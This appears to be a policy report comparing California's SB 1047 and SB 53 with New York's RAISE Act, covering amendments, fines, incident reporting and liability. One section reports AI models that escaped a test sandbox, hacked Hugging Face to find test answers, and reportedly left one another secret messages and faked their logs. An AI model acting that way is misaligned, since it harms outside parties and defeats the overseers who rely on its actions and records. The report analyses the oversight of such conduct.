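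Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the experts that this was not enough. A company that never expects to be held liable for damages has no reason to insure against them. They also argued that liability suits an uncertain technology because it costs a company little if the feared harm never happens and a lot if it does, and because it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the model best. They proposed adding "clear liability rules", particularly for people harmed by a product they never used.

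The final version left the draft's sentence about insurance unchanged but clarified that the proposed safe harbour was for outside researchers, not developers. The distinction matters because some commentators wanted to shield developers from lawsuits if they met transparency rules, a trade that Weil and Arnold considered risky.

The history of tobacco supports their side of the argument. The experts themselves say that lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' secrets and made them pay, although only after decades of avoidable deaths. Disclosure rules might have saved lives earlier, but nothing in that history suggests that the lawsuits were unnecessary.

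### From the draft to the final report

The most important additions between March and June were about what models could do. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. So less than nine months after the veto, Newsom had much of the evidence about capabilities he had asked for. A good deal of it came from reports that the companies published voluntarily and were free to stop publishing.

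The other changes were smaller. The experts acknowledged the First Amendment problem, raised the question of whistleblowers who are not employees, put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of incidents, and more sharply criticised thresholds based on compute alone.

### Did the experts recommend what Newsom had vetoed?

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes it as ironic that the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed", except that they didn't seriously discuss liability. The table compares the recommendations with the vetoed policies.

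| SB 1047 as passed | The working group |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Supported |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Supported outside assessment, but proposed no annual audit |
| Protect whistleblowers | Supported |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Supported reporting, but set no deadline |
| Cover models by compute and cost | Compute as a first filter at most |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No recommendation |
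| Be able to shut the model down | No recommendation |
| Take reasonable care, or face fines after harm or an imminent threat | No recommendation |

Transformer is right that the experts endorsed, in some form, most of the SB 1047 rules that would have produced information. But besides liability, they also left out the ban on risky releases and the duty to be able to shut a model down, the parts of the bill that could have stopped a developer from doing something it wanted to do. The rules they kept were close to the part of the bill that Anthropic had been willing to accept in July 2024, without the liability that Anthropic had offered in exchange.

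That helps to explain why both sides of the fight over SB 1047 could accept the draft. CalMatters reported praise from Wiener and from a technology trade association. The main complaint it reported came from Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who thought the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see. Wiener said his office was considering which recommendations to include in his new bill, SB 53. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, the California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as building on the experts' report.

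## What does California's SB 53 require, and what did it leave out?

SB 53 began as a bill to protect employees of AI developers who reported serious dangers. Scott Wiener proposed it in February 2025, five months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill also called for the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the governor's experts had published their final report. The legislature narrowed many of those rules in September.

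### The July versions

Wiener amended the bill on 8 July, according to the history in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025), and announced the change the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amended bill would require any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risks and what it did about them. The developer would also have to publish the results of its risk assessments with each new model and its assessments of models it used internally, and report serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

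Eight days later the bill reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had added an auditor's certificate to SB 1047 the year before. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams. Wiener agreed to add a yearly independent audit, but only from 2030, because there were still few qualified auditors. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own protocol and flag any passage too unclear to check. Unlike the auditor in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, this one could not have blocked a release.

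The committee's other changes mostly made the bill stricter. A developer would have to publish the capability thresholds it used to identify dangerous models, and tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. It would also have to explain why it released each model, and disclose whether it could shut its models down. The committee lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. To spare start-ups, it exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

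Legislators added the audit requirement to the bill in the 17 July text and had removed it by the 5 September text.

### The September changes

*Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, lists the removal of the audit requirement first among 13 recent changes. The privacy committee explained in its second analysis, dated 11 September 2025, that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Some changes that look technical removed a good deal from the bill.

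The revenue threshold rose from $100 million in the July text to $500 million in the final one. Larkfield, with revenue of $400 million, would have had every duty under the July text but has only a few under the final one.

The definition of a reportable incident narrowed too. The July version of the bill counted any theft of a model's weights, and any property damage caused by losing control of a model. The enacted law counts theft or loss of control only if it results in death or injury. It also dropped the requirement that developers report when a model first crosses a danger threshold.

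Legislators also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so it leaves out a criminal who attacks a power grid with a model's step-by-step help. The definition still covers expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

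Developers may now keep their assessments of internal use from the public and send the state confidential summaries. A false statement about catastrophic risk is no longer a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

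Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections, which were the bill's original subject. The July text protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The enacted version protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticised these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

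One September change strengthened the bill. The July text required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol. The September text also required the developer to "comply with" its own document, and listed failure to do so among the violations that can lead to a fine.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

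### The law in force

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. When Newsom signed it, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The heavier duties fall on developers, including Larkfield, that have more than $500 million in revenue when their affiliates are counted.

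Larkfield must first write and publish a frontier AI framework. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it guards unreleased weights against theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. Larkfield must describe its approach to each subject, but the law doesn't prescribe the approach. Larkfield must also review the framework every year.

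The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or evade control. The definition excludes drops in a company's share price and information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

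Larkfield must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. The report must include basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also summarise Larkfield's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Larkfield can put all this in the system card, a technical description that many developers already publish with a new model. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

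If Larkfield uses a model only inside the company, it doesn't have to publish a release report. Instead it sends the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. It does this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under California's public records law.

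Larkfield must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Besides the two kinds of incident that require a death or injury, the law covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls the duty to report deception a world first. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equally strict federal reporting rule instead, if one exists.

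SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue would still have a few duties under the law, such as avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general would need some other law to fine it for ignoring them.

### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its published safety policy mostly risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes or risk a fine. The developer chooses the precautions in that framework, so the state doesn't have to decide what they should be.

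Suppose Larkfield commits in its framework not to release a model that gives useful help to someone making a pathogen more infectious until outside biologists have tested the safeguards. Its own tests then show that its new model gives such help. If Larkfield releases the model without the outside testing, it breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt. If it also states in its transparency report that it followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation.

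If the framework had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", Larkfield could have considered them, decided against them and released the model. It would still have had to summarise the alarming result in its transparency report, but the attorney general could not have sued it for breaking its promise. The audit that legislators dropped in September was partly meant to address this, since the auditor would have pointed out promises too vague to test.

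Larkfield could also change its promise. The law lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive can therefore legally drop it from the framework before releasing a model. Journalists and competitors would see the change, which may deter some companies, but the attorney general could not object to the new framework merely because it was weaker.

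The new duty also helps whistleblowers. Most existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, as the governor's experts had pointed out, but under SB 53 a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework. California's older whistleblower statute, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place, protects any employee who reports that violation. An engineer outside the safety team has weaker protection if the company has followed its framework and the model still seems dangerous.

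### SB 53 beside SB 1047

SB 53 holds each large developer to its own framework, whereas the vetoed bill would have held every developer it covered to the same standard of reasonable care. The table compares the two bills, with the July text of SB 53 between them.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, 17 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
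| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a summary of the risks found |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to | Developer must disclose whether it can | No rule |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risks from internal use | Covered by the ban | Published assessments | Confidential summaries |
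| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Checks on cloud companies' large customers | Required | None | None |
| Injunctions | For any violation | To protect whistleblowers | To protect whistleblowers |

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could also have sought damages after a catastrophe. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that developers aren't liable under SB 53 for what others do with their models. An injured person can still sue under ordinary negligence law, because SB 53 doesn't change existing rights. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

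SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The attorney general can seek a fine as soon as a large developer breaks its framework or misses a deadline, without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. This is roughly the enforcement Anthropic had been willing to accept in 2024, but with a much smaller fine.

### Larkfield's maximum fines

SB 1047 based its fines on what Larkfield had spent on computing power, while SB 53 sets a fixed maximum for each violation.

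| What Larkfield did | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, 17 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a document late by mistake, with no danger to anyone | Nothing | $10,000, after 30 days to put it right | $1 million |
| Knowingly broke the rules and put lives at risk, first time | $15 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Did so again | $45 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The SB 1047 figures in the last two rows assume actual harm or an imminent threat.

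In September, SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million only for repeat offences of the worst kind, though legislators and journalists often describe the change as a general cut. The maximum stayed at $1 million for a first offence of that kind and rose from $10,000 to $1 million for a harmless mistake, because the final text dropped the July version's penalty tiers and its 30-day period for correcting a first error. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error". They were right about the maximum, but such a fine is unlikely because the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

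The enacted fine, at most $1 million per violation, is small for serious violations. Larkfield takes in that much about every eleven hours. If it broke its framework, lied about doing so and failed to report the resulting incident, it could owe $3 million. A company would probably lose more than that by delaying a major release for a month. If SB 53 deters such a company, the reason is more likely to be the publicity or lawsuits that might follow a violation than the fine.

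### The first test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched outside software, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one that was online. They then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its test.

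SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Without the September amendments, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The July text required a report whenever a developer lost control of a model and property was damaged, and it defined property to include intangible things. Under that text, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general if the break-in damaged any of Hugging Face's data or systems.

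Even under the enacted text, the answer is less clear than the official suggested. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on the incident. According to Mission Local, METR found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, but the state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

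Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may well be right about reporting and audits. The bill's ban is a weaker example because it exempted reasonable evaluation, and the models escaped during an evaluation. Without a required audit, METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed to examine just 18 days and not to assess the company's safeguards or response. An auditor with a legal right to the company's records would not have needed to accept those terms.

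The governor's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The recommendations don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the hack out of the state's reporting system. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

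### Enforcement and conduct in 2026

In February, before the hack, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His main case then concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot. In August he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

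LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes his charge that the company built AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users adequately. Poor safeguards alone do not violate SB 53. To win a penalty under that law, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, made a misleading statement, or failed to submit a required filing to the state.

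It is hard to tell whether the law has changed what developers do. A published framework is weak evidence of change, because the largest companies published theirs before the law required it. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

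Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. The evidence from the law's first months is discouraging. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the companies might have retreated further without SB 53. But the law was never likely to prevent this, because it lets a developer withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

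*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice, is more favourable. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, led the governor's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is not an outsider's assessment. But it too concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

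Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that covers only the critical safety incidents it has reviewed and does not name the companies. The state does not consider the Hugging Face hack a critical safety incident under the law. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures that models from Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' systems.

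## How did New York's RAISE Act come to resemble California's law?

The RAISE Act initially had more in common with SB 1047 than with SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's Assembly, introduced it in March 2025, when SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, a month before Scott Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53.

### The bill that Bores introduced

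As introduced, the RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by knowledge distillation, which uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Its duties applied to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models.

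The bill required large developers to write and publish a safety and security protocol and put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a model. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a crime with little human involvement. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

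The bill also required an annual independent audit with a published report. It protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had broken no law. A company had to publish a protocol before training the model that would make it a large developer. The maximum fine was 5 percent of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later violations, half the percentages in SB 1047.

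### What the legislature removed before the vote

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. By then legislators had deleted the audit, the whistleblower section and the duty to publish a protocol before training, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed contained neither the audit nor the whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly attributes the removal of both to her later amendments, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) wrongly lists an audit among the law's requirements.

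Legislators also replaced the percentages with fixed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For Larkfield, which had spent $150 million on computing power, the maximums rose from $7.5 million and $22.5 million. They fell for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. For one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation dropped from $50 million to $10 million.

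A less visible amendment weakened the ban on risky deployment by changing when harm caused by someone else with a model's help counted against the developer. In the March version, it counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to cause the harm. The June version required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct be foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and that a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. Releasing a model may make a biological attack easier without making one probable. A developer could therefore have argued that the ban did not cover the kind of misuse that most worried the bill's supporters.

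The June text was still much stricter than the final SB 53. The ban covered both the release of a model and the developer's own use of it, except for training and evaluation. The attorney general could seek a fine or an injunction for any breach, whereas SB 1047 as passed allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat. Developers also had to report events that hurt nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights or the failure of an important control, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

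Supporters and critics disagreed about what kind of bill this was. In the Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), a group of parents asked Hochul to sign the bill and wrote that it relied on "transparency rather than prescriptive mandates". That describes the protocol and the incident reports but not the ban. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, had asked her in June to veto the bill, partly because it would create liability for vague and unpredictable misuses. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. Although a judge would have made the final decision, the attorney general would have chosen whom to sue.

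### The December negotiation

According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the bill did not reach Hochul until December. California had enacted SB 53 in the meantime, so she had a finished alternative to work from.

New York governors can get a bill rewritten without vetoing it, through a chapter amendment. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, the governor and the legislators agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill to make the changes. Legislators who reject the governor's terms risk a veto, but the governor has to trust the legislature to pass the second bill, because the original text is the law until that bill takes effect.

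Hochul sent the sponsors her terms on 9 December, eleven days before her deadline. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cited two people who had seen the terms and said she had replaced the whole bill with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* also described the new text as nearly verbatim. Her version contained no ban on risky deployment, capped fines at $1 million, and covered companies based on their revenue instead of their spending on computing power.

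One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it" and saw little difference between signing such a text and vetoing the bill. Large developers already had the same duties in California, so the main effect would have been to let New York's attorney general punish them too. The sources also said that Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC, the local industry's lobbying group, which preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

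Critics also complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook" by removing the clause on distilled models. Legislators had included it to cover companies such as DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models with the help of larger ones. But the clause might not have worked, because the June text applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A foreign company that had cheaply distilled one or two would have been exempt.

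The talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislators won some changes, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul's draft had lengthened to 15 days, and made it apply as soon as a developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred. They also won a new state office with wider powers than California's agency. Developers would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. This wording could slightly help the attorney general against a company with an evasive framework.

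Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Berman and Oberfield report. This was a fair criticism of phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk". The amended act is more specific about the subjects a developer must write about, but not about which precautions are good enough, which it leaves to the developer to decide.

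The memo's list of agreed changes, as Davis Wright Tremaine quoted it, consists of additions, including published frameworks with standardised criteria, reports within 72 hours, and the new office. It does not mention the removal of the ban. It also includes a clause allowing a developer to say how little it knows about an incident if an unrelated company had modified the model, but the amended act omits that clause.

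Hochul also argued for uniformity, calling the law "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Technology lobbyists had argued for the same thing, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards reducing the patchwork of state rules. Uniformity saves companies work, but it can't explain why New York had to match California's weaker rule on each disputed point, because a developer that met a stricter New York standard would usually have met California's as well.

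### The amended act

Both houses had passed the second bill by 11 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows that the bill repealed all the original rules and replaced them with new ones that take effect on 1 January 2027.

Most of the RAISE Act's new text comes from California's law, including the compute threshold with no minimum cost, the $500 million revenue test, the frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, and the transparency report due when a model is released.

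| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Deploying a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with a summary of the risks | Allowed, with a summary of the risks |
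| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Report if it shows an increased risk | No report | No report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office for AI | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
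| Injunctions | For any violation | No provision | To protect whistleblowers |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Independent audit | None | None | None |

As the table shows, legislators won back the short deadline but had to accept California's narrow definition of an incident, so developers must report quickly on a much smaller set of events.

New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, as Morrison Foerster points out, so an engineer who wanted to report a danger would be better off in California. Bores's original bill would have protected more people than SB 53 does. Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", which is defensible on deadlines, fines and the regulator's powers.

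#### The new office

The most important difference from California's law may be New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already handles reports of cyberattacks on financial companies. Large developers fund the office, which receives their incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models. From 2028, it must also publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law.

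DIGIT can also make rules, a power that Cooley notes has no equivalent in SB 53. Through them, it can make developers report or publish more than the statute requires, such as what they did after an incident. The statute does not authorise DIGIT to set safety standards or forbid a release.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT every two years. Privately held developers must list in it everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement, which is less than a company the size of Larkfield takes in per minute.

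DIGIT had little time to prepare. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI, although the amended act does not require one. By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

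### The end of the deployment ban

The ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk was the last provision in either state's law that came close to a prior restraint, because a judge could have enforced it by blocking a release.

Hochul signed the original text on 19 December 2025, including its ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It was due to take effect ninety days later, on 19 March 2026, but she did not sign the repeal until 27 March. Read literally, the statute therefore banned such deployment in New York for eight days. This probably made no practical difference, because both houses had already voted for the repeal.

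Hochul said she objected to the bill's lack of specificity, but she could have addressed that without removing the ban. The legislature could have listed factors for judges to consider, as SB 1047 did, or let DIGIT define an unreasonable risk by regulation. Free speech concerns don't obviously explain the ban's removal either. In its veto request, NetChoice complained on First Amendment grounds that the bill compelled speech, an objection that applies to the surviving disclosure duties at least as much as to the ban.

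The amended act's opening findings retain a trace of the old standard. They state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later section makes this a duty.

### Larkfield under both versions

Suppose again that Larkfield's tests show its model giving useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen more infectious.

Under the June 2025 text, Larkfield has to publish its protocol before deployment and send copies to the attorney general and the homeland security division. It must keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It then has to decide whether the risk is unreasonable, because the text bans deployment if it is. Its lawyers can argue that a biological attack is not a "probable consequence" of the release, but if Larkfield releases the model and a judge disagrees, it faces a fine of up to $10 million and an order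 to withdraw the model. The ban also applies if only Larkfield's own staff use the model.

Under the amended act, Larkfield publishes its framework, files its disclosure statement and pays its share of DIGIT's costs. When it releases the model, it publishes a summary of the pathogen result. The release is lawful if Larkfield has kept the promises in its framework. If it has broken one, it can be fined up to $1 million, but the attorney general would need another statute to ask a judge to stop the release.

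Suppose Larkfield then spends $8 million distilling the model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run and just as helpful with pathogens. At Larkfield's prices, that buys about 10^25 operations. Under the June text, the small model is a frontier model because it cost more than $5 million. Under the amended act, it falls below the compute threshold, so Larkfield can release it without a transparency report.

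Next, a thief copies the original model's weights, but nobody is hurt. Under the June text, Larkfield would almost certainly have to report the theft within 72 hours, since an unknown person now has a model that helps with pathogens. Under the amended act, it would have to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or some other listed harm.

If Larkfield had the same model but only $400 million in revenue, with investors covering the rest of its costs, every duty in the June text would still apply. Under the amended act, Larkfield would have only the few duties that SB 53 also gives smaller developers, and the attorney general could not use the act to fine it for ignoring them.

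### Attempts to strengthen the law in 2026

In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill to bring back outside audits, one of the requirements the legislature had given up. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* reproduces the bill with Gounardes's memo, which argues that the RAISE Act "left a significant gap" because nobody checks whether companies follow their frameworks. The bill would require developers to hire an independent verifier every year, and from 2029 the verifier would need accreditation from DIGIT. The verifier would publish a summary of its findings but could not block a release. The bill has not left committee.

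The state has found another way to check some of the companies' claims. In November 2026, *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the state's own research centre would test models so that officials did not have to take developers at their word.

At the end of October, after the Hugging Face break-in, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright had proposed a much broader bill, RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whether or not they had any revenue. State-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. Developers would report quarterly on how much of their AI research they had automated, and DIGIT could limit the computing power they used for training if necessary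 to reduce catastrophic risks.

RAISE Act 2.0 would also let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the deployment of a model in New York. That would restore the remedy that disappeared with the ban, but for fewer companies. The new bill would cover Larkfield only if it had spent far more than the $150 million its model cost to train.

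## Did liability replace licensing?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law, neither require licences nor make developers pay for harm their models cause, although people often describe these bills as a shift from licensing to liability. Both laws fine developers for failing to publish documents, report incidents or keep their promises. Someone injured by a model can bring only the lawsuits that were already possible.

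The licensing proposals had the strongest liability provisions. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to let victims sue licensed companies, and the Center for AI Policy's bill would often have made developers liable without proof of negligence. The state laws contain neither the licences nor the new rights to sue.

### Four meanings of liability

In debates about these bills, "liability" can mean:

- a state fine for breaking the statute, even if nobody is hurt
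- a state fine for harm that results from breaking it
- a new right for injured people to sue
- existing law on negligence and defective products

Existing law already applies broadly. For example, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that the state's ordinary negligence rule applies to everyone.

| Bill | Fine without harm | Separate fine for harm | New right for victims to sue | Existing law |
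|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Left open | Left open | Yes | No Section 230 defence |
| SB 1047 as passed | Only for an imminent threat | Yes | No | Kept |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Yes | No | No | Kept |

Of the state bills, SB 1047 came closest to holding developers responsible after harm occurred. But a developer would have owed a fine only if it had also broken one of the bill's rules, and victims could not have sued under the bill. Scott Wiener abandoned this approach when he added transparency rules to SB 53 in July 2025. He ended one social media post about the change with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

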